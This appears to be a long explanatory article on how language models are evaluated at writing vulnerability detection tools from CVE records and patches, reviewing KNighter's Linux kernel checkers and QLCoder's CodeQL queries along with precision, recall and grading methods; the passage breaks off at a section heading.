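# Evaluating language models' ability to write security tools from patches and advisories

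## What the task is and how an answer is graded

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read private data or crash a server. After developers fix one, the public record often includes a notice describing the flaw, an entry in a catalogue and, if the source code is open, the changed lines. Security engineers use this material to write detection tools, meaning any programs, queries or rules that flag vulnerable code, vulnerable systems or attempted attacks. Since 2025, several research groups have given the same kind of material to large language models, AI systems that generate text and program code, and asked them to write the tool.

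An old flaw is worth detecting because the same mistake tends to recur. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (Qi, Li and Wang, 2026) describes three functions in one file that leaked leftover data because they used memory structures without clearing them first. The developers patched each function separately. The same mistake can also recur across projects. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) counts thirteen catalogued flaws in different Python projects in which outside data reached a system command without proper cleaning. Another instance of a known flaw, in the same code or in other code, is called a variant.

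### What becomes public, and what does not

Someone who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the supplier, who prepares a fix during an embargo, when both sides keep the flaw secret until an agreed publication date. The CVE Program (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) keeps the public catalogue, in which each flaw has a number, such as CVE-2021-32648. The program delegates the numbering to several kinds of organisation, many of them suppliers of the affected software. Each must publish a CVE record within 72 hours of disclosing a flaw it has numbered.

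The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require only that a CVE record name at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect, state the flaw's type or cause, describe it in prose and cite one public reference. The rules recommend listing the fixed versions, but they require neither that list nor a link to the patch.

For years, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) filled in part of what was missing from CVE records. Its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and lists of affected versions (Help Net Security, *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database*, 2026). Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST stopped trying to do this for every record. It now prioritises flaws in the US catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, software the federal government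 uses, and critical software such as operating systems and browsers (Help Net Security, *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog*, 2026). NIST (2026) announced that it would move backlogged records from before 1 March 2026 to a category named "Not Scheduled". The volume has kept growing, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in November that the year's disclosures had passed 100,000. A model that starts from a recent CVE record may therefore receive a product name, a weakness type and a short description, with nothing about the code.

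An advisory is a public notice that describes a vulnerability, the versions affected and usually the remedy. Qi and colleagues reproduce the advisory for CVE-2021-32648. An attacker who knew an administrator's username and could reach the password reset form could request a reset and then gain access with a specially crafted request. Two releases contained the fix, and users unable to upgrade could apply two listed code changes by hand. An engineer can learn from the advisory who is at risk and under what conditions, but not what the crafted request looks like or which line of code wrongly accepted it.

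The patch can close that gap, because it shows the code before and after the repair. In an open-source project, the patch is a fixing commit, one recorded change in the project's history. This commit is often hard to find. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping NVD Records to Their Vulnerability-fixing Commits*, found that only 6.7% of NVD records include a code repository link labeled as a patch. After also searching other references, six external databases and GitHub, they could connect 11.3% of records to a fixing commit. Some of the remaining records concern closed software, for which no public commit exists. Conversely, some commits repair a flaw without referring to a known vulnerability. *Revisiting Vulnerability Patch Localization* (2025) treats the search for these silent security patches as a separate task.

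A link with the right label can still lead to the wrong change. *ARVO* (2026) points out that the two databases record the patches people report to them and do not verify which one fixes the flaw. Qi and colleagues found 127 CVE records that list both the commit that introduced the flaw and the commit that removed it, without labels to tell them apart. They also examined 1,646 flaws with more than one patch and found that 641 had received an incomplete fix. The first patch for CVE-2012-0038, a flaw in a Linux file system, set an upper limit on a counter but kept it as a signed number, so a very large value could count as negative and pass the check. The complete fix came 18 days later. In the meantime, the first patch was in the open repository before the CVE was public and could have given attackers clues.

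Even a complete and correctly labelled patch shows what changed but not why the change makes the code safe, as Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Compilation Feedback*. Unrelated edits may surround the repair. The repair may also alter related components or configuration and leave the vulnerable code unchanged, as *Favia* (2026) notes. Wu and colleagues warn that translating such a change directly into a rule can produce a detector for the fix rather than the vulnerability.

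### Four kinds of detection tool

Checkers and queries look for the flaw in a program's source code. A checker is a module of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. The Clang Static Analyzer, a tool for C and related languages, explores the possible paths through a function and tracks values and regions of memory along each one. A checker adds the condition for a warning. CodeQL, another analyser, turns source code into a database that a query can search, for example for every route by which user input reaches a system command. Later sections cover KNighter, which has a model write checkers, and QLCoder, which has a model write CodeQL queries.

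A scanner template specifies a request to send to a running system and the features of the reply that reveal a vulnerable version, so it needs no source code. Nuclei, an open-source scanner, reads these templates from structured text files that volunteers and companies share.

Rules for web traffic detect attacks rather than the flaws they exploit. Each rule is a pattern that software compares with incoming requests, such as a particular address on the server combined with a suspicious value in one field. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon Web Services that writes these rules, mostly from Nuclei templates.

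Rules for logs search the records that computers and cloud services keep of their own activity. If a web server suddenly starts a command shell, the log records it, even when the request that caused it looked harmless. CTI-REALM tests how well models write these rules from threat reports, which describe how particular attackers work.

### How the task differs from its neighbours

A language model can also read a function and answer directly whether it is vulnerable, but each new function needs another run of the model. A finished checker runs as ordinary software that can scan millions of lines, and an engineer can read and correct it. Some systems fall in between. *TyPatch* (2026) separates systems in which a model writes a complete checker from those in which rules taken from patches only pick out candidates, and a model must still judge each candidate during the scan. Wu and colleagues'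 BugStone-E2E works in the second way. Its rules point to particular calls in the code, and model-driven agents decide which of those calls are dangerous. Its success rate thus depends on both the rules and the judging model.

Writing a fix is a narrower job in one respect, because a fix has to make only one place in one program safe. A model may manage that with a standard repair, without working out where else the same condition could hold. Testers can check the fix by attacking the program again. Wu and colleagues require the attack to fail on the patched program and to succeed again after they remove the patch, which rules out the possibility that the attack failed only because the program had stopped working.

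An exploit needs only one input that works against one vulnerable system, and success is usually visible. A detection tool must also run on large amounts of harmless code or traffic without raising false alarms. Scanner templates are the detection tools most like exploits, because a template has to provoke a response that only a vulnerable system would give.

### A worked example

Take an invented C program that copies a name out of a network message. The function `malloc` asks the operating system for memory and returns a pointer to it, or the special value `NULL` if no memory is available. The program never checks for `NULL`. When memory runs out, it writes to an invalid address and crashes, and an attacker who can exhaust the memory can therefore take the service down. The patch adds two lines, which the plus signs mark:

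```c
 char *name = malloc(len + 1);
+if (name == NULL)
+    return -1;
 memcpy(name, msg->data, len);
```

Elsewhere in the same program, the same mistake appears in another form:

```c
struct user *u = malloc(sizeof *u);
u->age = age;
```

A model could write three different rules from this patch. Rule A matches the exact original text, the `malloc` line with the `memcpy` line directly below it. It needs both lines because the patch leaves the `malloc` line unchanged, so matching that line alone would also flag the patched code. Rule B flags every call to `malloc`. Rule C follows each path from an allocation and warns if the program uses the pointer before comparing it with `NULL`.

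The obvious way to grade these tools is a two-sided test, in which a tool must flag the vulnerable version of the code and give no warnings on the fixed one. In Yi and colleagues' notation, a tool passes when *n*<sub>v</sub> > 0 and *n*<sub>f</sub> = 0, where *n*<sub>v</sub> and *n*<sub>f</sub> are the numbers of warnings on the vulnerable and fixed versions.

| Rule | Vulnerable version | Patched version | Two-sided test | The variant |
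|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: original text | warning | silent | pass | missed |
| B: every allocation | warning | warning | fail | flagged |
| C: use before check | warning | silent | pass | flagged |

Rule A passes the two-sided test because the new lines separate the two old ones, so the text no longer matches. It contains nothing about memory or `NULL`, and renaming one variable would stop it from matching the unsafe code. Rule B flags the variant only because it flags everything, and it would still give warnings if every allocation in the program were checked. Rule C expresses the condition that made the code unsafe. Rules A and C get the same mark on that test, so an evaluator needs variants to tell them apart.

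Yi and colleagues work through a real case with a similar structure. A Linux display driver had an array with *N* entries, numbered from 0 to *N* − 1. A loop ran while `i < N` and read both entry `i` and entry `i + 1`, so its last pass could read entry *N*, which does not exist. The patch changed the limit to `i < N - 1`. A model-written checker looked for a read at `i + 1` without a surrounding `if` statement. The patch left that read in place, so the checker warned on both versions. Their system, SemWeaver, revised the checker to compare the largest index in the loop with the size of the array, and the revised checker passed. The researchers then built 114 small programs around the same pattern, some safe and some not, with different names, array sizes and ways of writing the loop. SemWeaver's checker was right on all 114. KNighter's own revision procedure had left the original fault in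 the checker, and its version was right on 56.

The test carries over easily to scanner templates, with a vulnerable and a patched installation replacing the two versions of the code. It has to change for traffic and log rules, because these should flag a malicious request even when the server it targets is patched. Evaluators therefore check whether these rules flag attacks and ignore harmless activity.

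### Precision, recall and F1

The two-sided test gives a pass or a fail on one flaw. When a tool runs over a whole program or a day's traffic, precision and recall are the useful measures. Precision is the share of the tool's alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it flags.

Suppose that the invented program contains 200 allocations and that 15 of them lack the check. A first draft of Rule C produces 40 alerts, of which 10 are correct. The other 30 are false alarms, perhaps because the programmers put the check inside a helper function that the rule does not follow. It misses 5 real cases. With TP for correct alerts (true positives), FP for false alarms (false positives) and FN for missed cases (false negatives), the scores are:

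- precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 10 / 40 = 25%
- recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 10 / 15 = 67%
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 20 / 55 = 0.36

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. The ordinary average here would be 0.46. The difference between the two averages matters more when a tool's precision and recall are far apart. Rule B flags all 200 allocations and so finds all 15 real cases, which gives it a recall of 100%, a precision of 7.5% and an F1 of only 0.14. Rule A raises a single, correct alert, which gives it a precision of 100%, a recall of 7% and an F1 of about 0.13. The draft of Rule C scores well above both, despite its false alarms.

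An F1 score doesn't show whether a tool's errors are mostly false alarms or missed cases, and the two are rarely equally harmful. Garg and colleagues prioritize precision for web traffic because a false alarm marks an ordinary user as an attacker. In a one-off search for a severe flaw, a team might accept many false alarms to avoid missing a case. Measuring recall requires knowing every real case, which is impossible for a large program that hasn't been fully examined. Researchers who search such code can usually report how many of their findings were real, but not how many flaws they missed.

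F1 also depends on what counts as a case. Yi and colleagues started from 39 non-randomly selected draft checkers for Linux flaws and treated each vulnerable version as a real case and each fixed version as a harmless one. Initially, 15 checkers warned on both versions and 24 on neither, so none passed the two-sided test. The set still had an F1 of 0.435, from 15 correct alerts, 15 false alarms and 24 misses. Two variants of their revision method later reached the same F1 of 0.575, although five checkers passed the two-sided test under one and eight under the other. F1 computed this way therefore does not show how many checkers tell the two versions apart.

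### Grading methods

The evaluations in the following sections combine several methods:

- Compilation checks whether the analyser or scanner accepts the tool and can run it at all.
- The two-sided test compares the tool's output on the vulnerable and the patched version, or on attacks and harmless activity.
- In a search of new code, researchers run the tool on software where the flaw is not yet known and ask developers to confirm the findings; *KNighter* (2025) reports 92 new Linux kernel bugs found in this way, 77 of them confirmed.
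- With live traffic, engineers run a rule over requests to real servers and examine who sent the ones that it flags.
- For recorded attacks, evaluators save the logs of known attacks and count how many of the attack events a rule retrieves.
- A model judge is a language model that reads another model's tool, often next to the description of the flaw, and scores it.
- In human review, security engineers read the tool or its alerts and decide whether to accept them.

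## KNighter: source-code checkers from Linux kernel patches

Researchers were already automating the writing of code rules without language models. RhoSynth, which Pranav Garg and Srinivasan Sengamedu presented in *Synthesizing Code Quality Rules from Examples* (2022), built rules from developers' code changes. AutoChecker, the system in *Write Your Own CodeChecker* (2024), uses a language model to write checkers for PMD, an open-source static analyser. It starts from a rule and a full set of tests, both of which someone has to write. In each round, AutoChecker gives the model the rule, a template, one test case, relevant parts of PMD's API and the model's previous draft. It then runs the new draft on the tests and keeps the failed ones for further rounds, until the checker passes them all or stops improving.

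KNighter uses a patch to show the model what the flaw was, and the code before and after the patch provides a test. The researchers applied KNighter to the Linux kernel, which has more than 30 million lines of code. The memory-allocation function `devm_kzalloc` alone appears more than 7,000 times in 5,400 files. Having a model read every use would be expensive, so KNighter uses the Clang Static Analyzer to search the code.

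### One patch, step by step

*KNighter* illustrates the method with a patch to a driver for SPI, a connection between a processor and nearby chips. The driver requested memory through `devm_kzalloc`, which returns `NULL` when it fails, and used the result without checking it. The patch added two lines after this call to return the kernel's out-of-memory error code if the pointer is `NULL`. This is the same mistake as in the invented `malloc` program in the previous section.

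**Extracting the pattern.** KNighter gives the model the changed lines, the developer's message and the full text of each function that the patch touched. The model must then state the root cause specifically enough to identify the old code. This patch would support a broad pattern (check every pointer that might be `NULL`) or a narrow one (check what `devm_kzalloc` returns). KNighter favours the narrow one, because a checker for the broad pattern would have to identify every kernel function that can return `NULL`, and models struggle to write it correctly. However, a narrow checker misses the same mistake when it involves any other function.

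**Planning.** The model then writes a plan in ordinary language. For this patch, the checker should track memory from `devm_kzalloc`, mark it as checked when the program tests it for `NULL`, and warn if the program uses unchecked memory. The prompt lists nine helper functions that the researchers wrote for routine work inside the analyser.

**Writing the checker.** The model fills in a template, with three complete examples to imitate. Designing and writing the checkers for those examples took the researchers about 40 hours. The Clang Static Analyzer calls particular functions of a checker when particular events occur along a path through the code, and the checker for this patch has four of them:

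- `checkPostCall` runs after a function call. If the call was to `devm_kzalloc`, it records the returned memory as unchecked.
- `checkBranchCondition` runs at an `if`. It recognises the usual ways of testing for `NULL` and marks the memory as checked.
- `checkLocation` runs when the program accesses memory, and it warns if that memory is still unchecked.
- `checkBind` runs at an assignment. It records that two pointers now refer to the same memory, so that the checker can follow the memory under either name.

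The model's draft checkers often fail to compile because they use names or types that the analyser's library does not define. KNighter passes the compiler's error messages back to the model, which gets up to five attempts to fix the code.

**Validating against the patch.** KNighter runs the compiled checker on the affected files as they were before and after the patch. Its criterion is looser than the two-sided test. If *N*<sub>buggy</sub> and *N*<sub>patched</sub> are the numbers of warnings before and after, a checker is "valid" when

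*N*<sub>buggy</sub> > *N*<sub>patched</sub> and *N*<sub>patched</sub> < 50.

A checker that gives twelve warnings before the patch and eleven after it would therefore be valid. This leniency has some justification, because a file may contain other unchecked calls that the patch left alone, and a good checker should still flag those. But the remaining eleven warnings could also be false alarms. If a checker fails validation, KNighter starts again from the pattern, with at most ten attempts per patch in the main experiment.

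KNighter then runs the valid checker over the whole kernel in a trial scan that stops after an hour or 100 warnings. It picks five warnings at random and asks the model whether each is a real bug that matches the pattern. A checker counts as "plausible" if it produces fewer than 20 warnings in total, or if the model rejects at most one of the five. Otherwise the model revises it, for up to three rounds.

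A draft checker from the SPI patch wrongly flagged a function that does test its pointer for `NULL`, using `if (unlikely(!pmx))`. The checker didn't recognise the test inside `unlikely`, which only tells the compiler that the condition will rarely be true. The model identified the false alarm during triage and extended the checker to handle this form. KNighter accepts a revision only if the known false alarms disappear and the checker still passes validation on the original patch.

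The resulting checker found three new flaws. One of them, CVE-2024-50103, is in an audio driver for Qualcomm chips. The driver stored the result of `devm_kzalloc` and wrote to it without checking it first. The researchers found at least six earlier patches for the same mistake in the kernel's history, going back to 2017 or earlier.

### Results on 61 patches

For the main evaluation, the researchers searched the kernel's history by keyword and chose 61 commits that fixed ten types of bug. They included a commit only if two researchers independently agreed on its type, and they aimed for at least five commits of each type. The sample therefore does not reflect how often each type occurs. The evaluation used o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025.

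KNighter produced a valid checker for 39 of the 61 commits (64%). Of these, 26 were plausible straight away and another 11 after refinement. These 37 give the paper's headline figure of "high-quality" checkers for 61% of the commits.

| Bug type | What the program does wrong | Commits | Valid | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null pointer dereference | uses a pointer that may be `NULL` | 6 | 5 | 4 |
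| Integer overflow | computes a number too large for its type | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Out-of-bounds access | reads or writes outside an array | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Buffer overflow | copies more data than a buffer can hold | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Memory leak | fails to release memory | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Use after free | uses memory it has already released | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Double free | releases the same memory twice | 8 | 7 | 6 |
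| Use before initialisation | reads a variable before setting it | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Concurrency | lets parallel tasks interfere | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Misuse | uses a function or interface wrongly | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **61** | **39** | **37** |

The three complete examples in the prompt cover a null pointer dereference, a use before initialisation and a double free. KNighter also had its highest success rates on these three types, producing valid checkers for 16 of 19 commits (84%), compared with 23 of 42 (55%) for the other seven types. The examples may have helped most with similar bugs, or these types may be easier to express as a checker, but there are too few commits per type to tell. Another experiment suggests that the choice of examples matters less than this pattern implies. On a sample of 20 commits, two of each type, the researchers replaced the three fixed examples with others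 retrieved from the analyser's 118 official checkers. KNighter produced 12 valid checkers either way, though the longer official examples roughly doubled the number of tokens, the units of text by which providers charge.

KNighter failed to produce a valid checker for 22 commits. The researchers attribute 2 of these failures to a wrong pattern, 7 to a wrong plan and 13 to a wrong implementation, the last of the three steps. A common implementation problem was that the compiler had replaced calls to functions such as `memset` with equivalent code, so checkers looking for those calls missed them. Buffer overflows were difficult because the analyser often can't determine a buffer's size without running the program. Use-after-free and concurrency bugs depend on the order of events, sometimes across parallel tasks, and the researchers think it is hard for current models to write precise checkers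 for them.

Across all 61 commits, 273 attempts failed. Of these, 65 did not compile, one crashed while running, and 207 ran but did not distinguish between the two versions of the code. Of those 207, 34 warned on both versions and 173 on neither, so most of the failed checkers that compiled missed the bug they were based on. The researchers suggest that some of the checkers that missed their bug could still find similar ones elsewhere, because an unusual detail of the original code may have caused an otherwise sound rule to miss it. That is possible, but there is no evidence that a checker works if it has never flagged a known bug.

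Writing checkers for all 61 commits took 15.9 hours and cost about $0.24 per commit in model charges. These figures exclude the 40 hours of human work on the examples. The valid checkers averaged about 126 lines, and 37 of the 39 followed separate paths through the code, which a simple text search cannot do.

On the 20-commit sample, the researchers also removed the separate pattern and planning steps and had the model write the checker directly. Valid checkers fell from 12 to 8, and attempts with compile errors rose from 28 to 52. When the researchers instead changed the model, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-source DeepSeek-R1 each produced 11 valid checkers. Google's Gemini-2-flash produced 4, with 130 compile errors, many of them from calls to analyser functions that do not exist. A model that writes acceptable code in general can evidently still fail at this task because it does not know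 the analyser's library well enough.

### False alarms before and after filtering

The paper's 32% false-alarm rate applies to reports that passed several filters. Of the 37 plausible checkers, 16 reported no bugs in the kernel. The model triaged all the reports from the rest and kept 90. The researchers checked those 90 by hand and found 61 real bugs and 29 false alarms. The rate therefore reflects both the checkers and the triage, and an engineer who ran the checkers alone would probably see more false alarms.

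How many more is uncertain, because *KNighter* does not measure one set of checkers before and after refinement. A separate test of the triage step gives the best indication. The researchers hand-labelled 79 reports from 18 valid checkers, taking up to five from each. Only 7 reports were real bugs, so 91% were false alarms. The model kept all 7 real bugs and discarded 50 of the false alarms, but it kept the other 22, so 76% of the remaining reports were false alarms. Running the triage five times and taking a majority vote made little difference.

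The paper does not explain why triage left 76% false alarms in one set of reports and 32% in the other. The smaller sample drew on all the valid checkers, including any that never became plausible, which may explain part of the difference. The limit of five reports per checker also gives a noisy checker as much weight as one that finds many real bugs. Whatever the reason, 32% is a poor estimate of the false-alarm rate for a new KNighter checker.

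Of the 29 false alarms in the larger set, 18 occurred because the checker did not track the program's state correctly, for instance by not accounting for an earlier line that had already validated a pointer. Another 6 occurred because the checker applied its pattern too broadly, and 5 because the pattern was imprecise.

In one false alarm, neither the checker nor the model that triaged its report took into account whether the function could return before a pointer received a value. The original bug was in a network driver, where the kernel would automatically free a pointer when the function ended. If the function returned before the pointer had received a value, the kernel would try to free a meaningless address. The checker made from the patch for this bug flagged such pointers when they had no initial value. It then flagged a function that reads security certificates, where the pointer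 also starts without a value but receives one before the function can return.

### What the count of 92 bugs measures

KNighter's checkers found 92 previously unknown bugs in the Linux kernel that had been there for 4.3 years on average. Kernel developers confirmed 77 of them and fixed 57, and 30 have CVE numbers. This is good evidence that at least some of the checkers capture more than the text of the patches they were generated from.

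CVE-2024-50259 is an example of a bug that KNighter found using a patch to a different driver. The patch fixed code that copied text from a user into a 64-byte buffer. C marks the end of a string with a zero byte, so the patch limited the copy to one byte less than the buffer's size. The driver with the new bug checked the length but allowed the text to fill the whole buffer and never added the zero, so later code could read past the end. A search for the original lines would not have found this bug.

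The count of 92 bugs doesn't measure KNighter's success rate. Recall is unknown, as in any search of code that nobody has fully examined, and the count doesn't show what share of patches lead to a useful checker. The bugs came from the 61 commits in the main evaluation and another 100 null-pointer commits, which the researchers collected automatically after noticing that KNighter did well on that type. The extra commits contributed 30 of the bugs. Adding more patches of a productive type raises the total without improving the method.

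The 92 bugs are unevenly distributed. Null pointer dereferences account for 54, while use after free and use before initialisation account for one each. Drivers contain 67 of the bugs, partly because they make up so much of the kernel. Checkers from 39 of the 161 commits, about a quarter, found at least one new bug, and five checkers found five or more each. That fraction is closer to a success rate than the total of 92 is, although it still depends on how many similar bugs remained in the kernel.

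Some of the totals also grow after the experiment ends. An earlier version of *KNighter* listed 16 CVE numbers and the final version lists 30, though both report 92 bugs, 77 confirmations and 57 fixes.

For comparison, the researchers ran Smatch, a static analyser with expert-written checks that is widely used by kernel developers. Smatch reported 1,970 errors and 2,870 warnings across the kernel but found none of the real bugs that KNighter had found. Its null-pointer check estimates the range of values a variable can take, but it doesn't account for the fact that `devm_kzalloc` can return `NULL`, which KNighter derived from a patch.

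This supports the claim that the two tools find different bugs, but it doesn't show that KNighter is better, because the researchers did not check how many of Smatch's correct findings KNighter would miss. The choice of bugs also favours KNighter, because developers who use Smatch have probably already fixed many of the problems it can detect. Any other tool that looks for new bugs in the same code will therefore tend to find ones that Smatch misses.

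### An independent test

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured what share of a set of known flaws KNighter detected, which the original evaluation had not done. They compared KNighter with four other specialised systems that use language models, two general coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code) and four traditional analysers. One part used 265 known flaws, 110 of them in C or C++, the languages KNighter can handle. These 110 were memory leaks, uses after free and null pointer dereferences. The other part used current versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, nine of them in C or C++, whose flaws were not known in advance.

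The team reused 18 patches from the original KNighter evaluation and generated one set of checkers from them with o3-mini and another with the much newer GPT-5.4. Neither set found any of the 110 known flaws.

On the nine C and C++ projects, the o3-mini checkers gave 48 warnings, of which 9 were correct (81% false alarms). The checkers from the newer GPT-5.4 gave 270, of which 12 were correct (96% false alarms). Codex judged the warnings with access to each project's code. The researchers checked 621 of its labels by hand, across all the tools, and agreed with 94%.

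Many of KNighter's warnings were false, but so were 86% of the warnings from both CodeQL and the Clang Static Analyzer's own checkers on the same nine projects. KNighter cost an average of $0.34 per project with o3-mini, while RepoAudit, in which the model itself traces paths through the code, cost $173 with its original model. Codex gave only 2 wrong warnings out of 22 and cost about $5 per project across both languages.

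Li and colleagues attribute the missed flaws mainly to incomplete knowledge of the functions each project uses. In an earlier version of the study, they used 64 C and C++ flaws, all from the Linux kernel. KNighter found none of those either, and they traced every miss to checkers that did not name the relevant functions. One flaw was a memory leak: the program obtained a network packet buffer from `dev_alloc_skb` and returned early without releasing it. KNighter's checkers recognised only a few functions for releasing memory, such as `kfree`.

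Codex found 90% of the memory leaks and Claude Code found 96% when the researchers told them which functions allocate and release memory in each project. The researchers left KNighter out of that experiment because its finished checkers have particular function names built in.

The false alarms had a similar cause. For both models, about 79% of KNighter's false alarms occurred mainly because it classified harmless operations as relevant to a vulnerability. That share may be somewhat inflated, because the annotators assigned each false alarm one main cause and considered this one first, so false alarms that also had other causes were counted here. In the original evaluation, however, the most common fault was losing track of the program's state.

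### Why the two accounts differ

Most of the gap in detection comes from the different tasks in the two studies. In the original evaluation, KNighter received the patch for a flaw and had to recognise that same flaw. In the later study, it received 18 patches and had to find 110 other flaws. KNighter is designed to write narrow checkers, and a rule about `devm_kzalloc` will not find a packet buffer that is never released, however well the rule is written. The recall of zero in the later study means that the 18 narrow rules covered none of the test set, which does not contradict the finding that KNighter wrote a valid checker for 64% of commits.

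The later result of zero, however, limits *KNighter*'s broader claim that the method can scale static analysis to diverse kinds of bug. It suggests that a team would need a great many patches before the checkers covered even the common kinds. Neither study directly tested how well a single checker generalises, which would mean starting from one patch, collecting the known variants of that flaw and counting how many the checker finds.

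The two false-alarm rates, 32% and 81%, are also closer than they look. The 32% rate applies only to plausible checkers after triage. In the original researchers' smaller sample, 91% of reports were false before triage and 76% after, and the later study's 81% falls between the two. The mix of bugs also differs. All 48 o3-mini warnings in the later study came from the kernel's network drivers, in the use-after-free part of the test. The original paper lists use-after-free as one of its weaknesses, with valid checkers for only 3 of 7 commits. Timing probably had an effect too, since kernel developers had already fixed many of the bugs that checkers from these same patches could find.

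GPT-5.4 did no better than o3-mini, and differences in setup do not explain this, since both worked from the same patches. Li and colleagues argue that a fixed sequence of steps limits what a stronger model can contribute, noting that Codex outperformed RepoAudit when both used GPT-5.4. The evidence from KNighter is weaker because the researchers ran each configuration only once, and 265 of the 270 GPT-5.4 warnings came from the network drivers, so one or two overly broad checkers could have produced most of them.

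## QLCoder: CodeQL queries from vulnerability records

Like KNighter, QLCoder starts from a known flaw and its patch, but it writes CodeQL queries for Java programs instead of Clang checkers. *QLCoder* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the system, first presented as *FineNib*, on 176 catalogued flaws. Every query compiled, and 53.4% passed a version of the two-sided test.

### What a query contains

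CodeQL's database records a program's classes, functions, calls and variables, and CodeQL can work out how values move between them. Many security queries ask whether data from an attacker can reach an operation where it does harm. Suppose a website lets visitors download files by name. A visitor who asks for `../../passwords.txt` may receive a file from outside the download folder, unless the program rejects names that contain `..`. Security engineers call this flaw path traversal, and a query for it has up to four parts:

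- A source is a point where untrusted data enters the program, here the file name in the request.
- A sink is an operation that is dangerous with untrusted data, here the opening of the file.
- A sanitiser is a step that makes the data safe, here the check for `..`. CodeQL stops following the data at this point.
- An additional flow step tells CodeQL that data continues from one place to another where its own analysis would lose track.

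CodeQL then reports every path from a source to a sink that avoids the sanitisers. The engineer only describes the sources, sinks and sanitisers, and CodeQL does the tracking, whereas KNighter's checkers had to keep their own record of which memory was safe. However, the description has to be written in CodeQL's own language, which models write badly.

### Outdated and invented syntax

Models are trained on far less CodeQL than widely used languages such as C++, in which KNighter's checkers are written. According to Wang and colleagues, even leading models produce syntax that newer versions of CodeQL have replaced. GitHub, which maintains CodeQL, announced a new way of writing data-flow queries in August 2023, so many of the older public queries available for training use an outdated form. The experiments used a CodeQL version from July 2025, four months after the training cut-off of the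 main model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

The compiler rejects names that don't exist, but it can't detect a valid name used in the wrong place. For example, a query that looks for calls to `read` in a program that uses `readValue` will compile and run but find nothing.

One way to reduce such errors is to give the model a smaller language. *Automated Static Vulnerability Detection via a Holistic Neuro-symbolic Approach* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this with MoCQ, a system that uses subsets of CodeQL and of the query language of Joern, another code analyser. MoCQ allows up to 1,000 rounds of correction, and its queries found seven new flaws in real applications. QLCoder instead keeps the full language and gives the model tools for looking things up.

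### From an XML flaw to a query

CVE-2025-27136 is a flaw in LocalS3, a Java storage server of about 14,000 lines. Clients create a storage area, or bucket, by sending the server an XML document. Such a document may begin with a document type definition (DTD), which can declare an external entity, a short name that the parser replaces with the contents of a file or web address. An attacker could therefore declare an entity that points to an internal address and make the server fetch it. The fix turns DTDs off in the object that configures the parser. In simplified form, it adds one line:

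```java
input.setProperty(SUPPORT_DTD, false);
```

This line is in a different file from the code that parses the request. The program stores the parser in a registry of shared services and retrieves it later. The patch therefore shows the missing setting, but not where untrusted data enters or which call parses it.

The paper's main example query fills in all four parts. Its source is a call to `getBody`, which returns the contents of a web request, and its sink is the data passed to the parser's `readValue` function. Additional flow steps cover the registry, among other things, and the sanitiser is a `setProperty` call that turns DTDs off.

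An early draft of the query gave no warnings on either version of LocalS3. By the fifth round, the model's query gave two warnings on the vulnerable version and none on the fixed one. The search took 32 minutes and cost $2.18.

The appendix prints a different successful query for the same flaw. It follows the object that configures the parser, rather than the web request, and warns if the program passes this object on without first disabling DTDs or external entities. This query could find the mistake in a program that doesn't receive its XML through a web request, but it would also warn about programs that only read XML from trusted files.

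The appendix query also appears to depend on a detail of LocalS3's code. It treats any use of a variable declared as a `WstxInputFactory` as a new source. A program that declared its variable this way and disabled DTDs correctly would probably still trigger a warning, because the variable's next use after the sanitiser would count as a new source. Testing on LocalS3 alone can't reveal this fault, because LocalS3 declares its variable with a more general type and the clause has no effect there.

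### How the search works

QLCoder receives the CVE description, the patch, and the vulnerable and fixed versions of the project. The researchers filtered the patches by hand to keep only the files related to each flaw, so the model did not have to sort through all the unrelated edits in real commits. The model also gets a query template with blanks for the sources, sinks, sanitisers and additional flow steps.

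The model works inside Claude Code. It analyses the flaw in one session and then has up to ten rounds to write a successful query. In each round it can use its tools up to 50 times before submitting a draft.

One tool is a language server, the kind of program that suggests names and underlines errors in a code editor. The model can use it to check which names are valid at a given position, what a name means, where it is defined and which errors the draft contains. The other main tool is a searchable database of documentation for the right version of CodeQL, example queries, definitions of weakness types, notes on the flaws and their patches, and syntax trees of the changed code. A syntax tree breaks code down into elements such as calls and variables, which helps the model describe them in CodeQL's terms.

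The model did worse when the researchers gave it more freedom. When it could compile and run queries at will, it overused these slow operations. Web searches filled its context with irrelevant material, and keeping the conversation from earlier rounds also reduced quality. In the final design, the model starts each round in a new conversation, with its previous draft and a report on how that draft performed.

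A separate program writes this report after compiling the draft and running it on both versions. The draft succeeds if it meets three conditions:

1. It compiles and runs.
2. On the vulnerable version, at least one reported path passes through code that the patch changed.
3. On the fixed version, no reported path passes through that code.

In practice, the program checks which changed methods (the functions of a Java class) the query's reported paths pass through. Warnings elsewhere don't count against the query, even on the fixed version. This makes sense because a large project may contain other instances of the same flaw, but it also means that noisy queries can succeed. One successful query for a flaw in XWiki had a precision of 5%, meaning that about 19 in 20 of its reported paths did not touch the patched code.

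If a draft fails, the report gives the number of warnings on each version and lists the changed methods that the query reached, missed or still flagged after the fix. It also suggests what to do next. In the paper's example from AntiSamy, a library that removes dangerous code from web pages, the second draft gave eight warnings on each version and flagged the changed method `startElement` in both. The report suggested adding conditions to exclude this method in the fixed version. The draft was far from describing the real flaw. It looked for suspicious text in the source code and treated `assertTrue`, a function for automated tests, as a sanitiser.

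### Results by type of flaw

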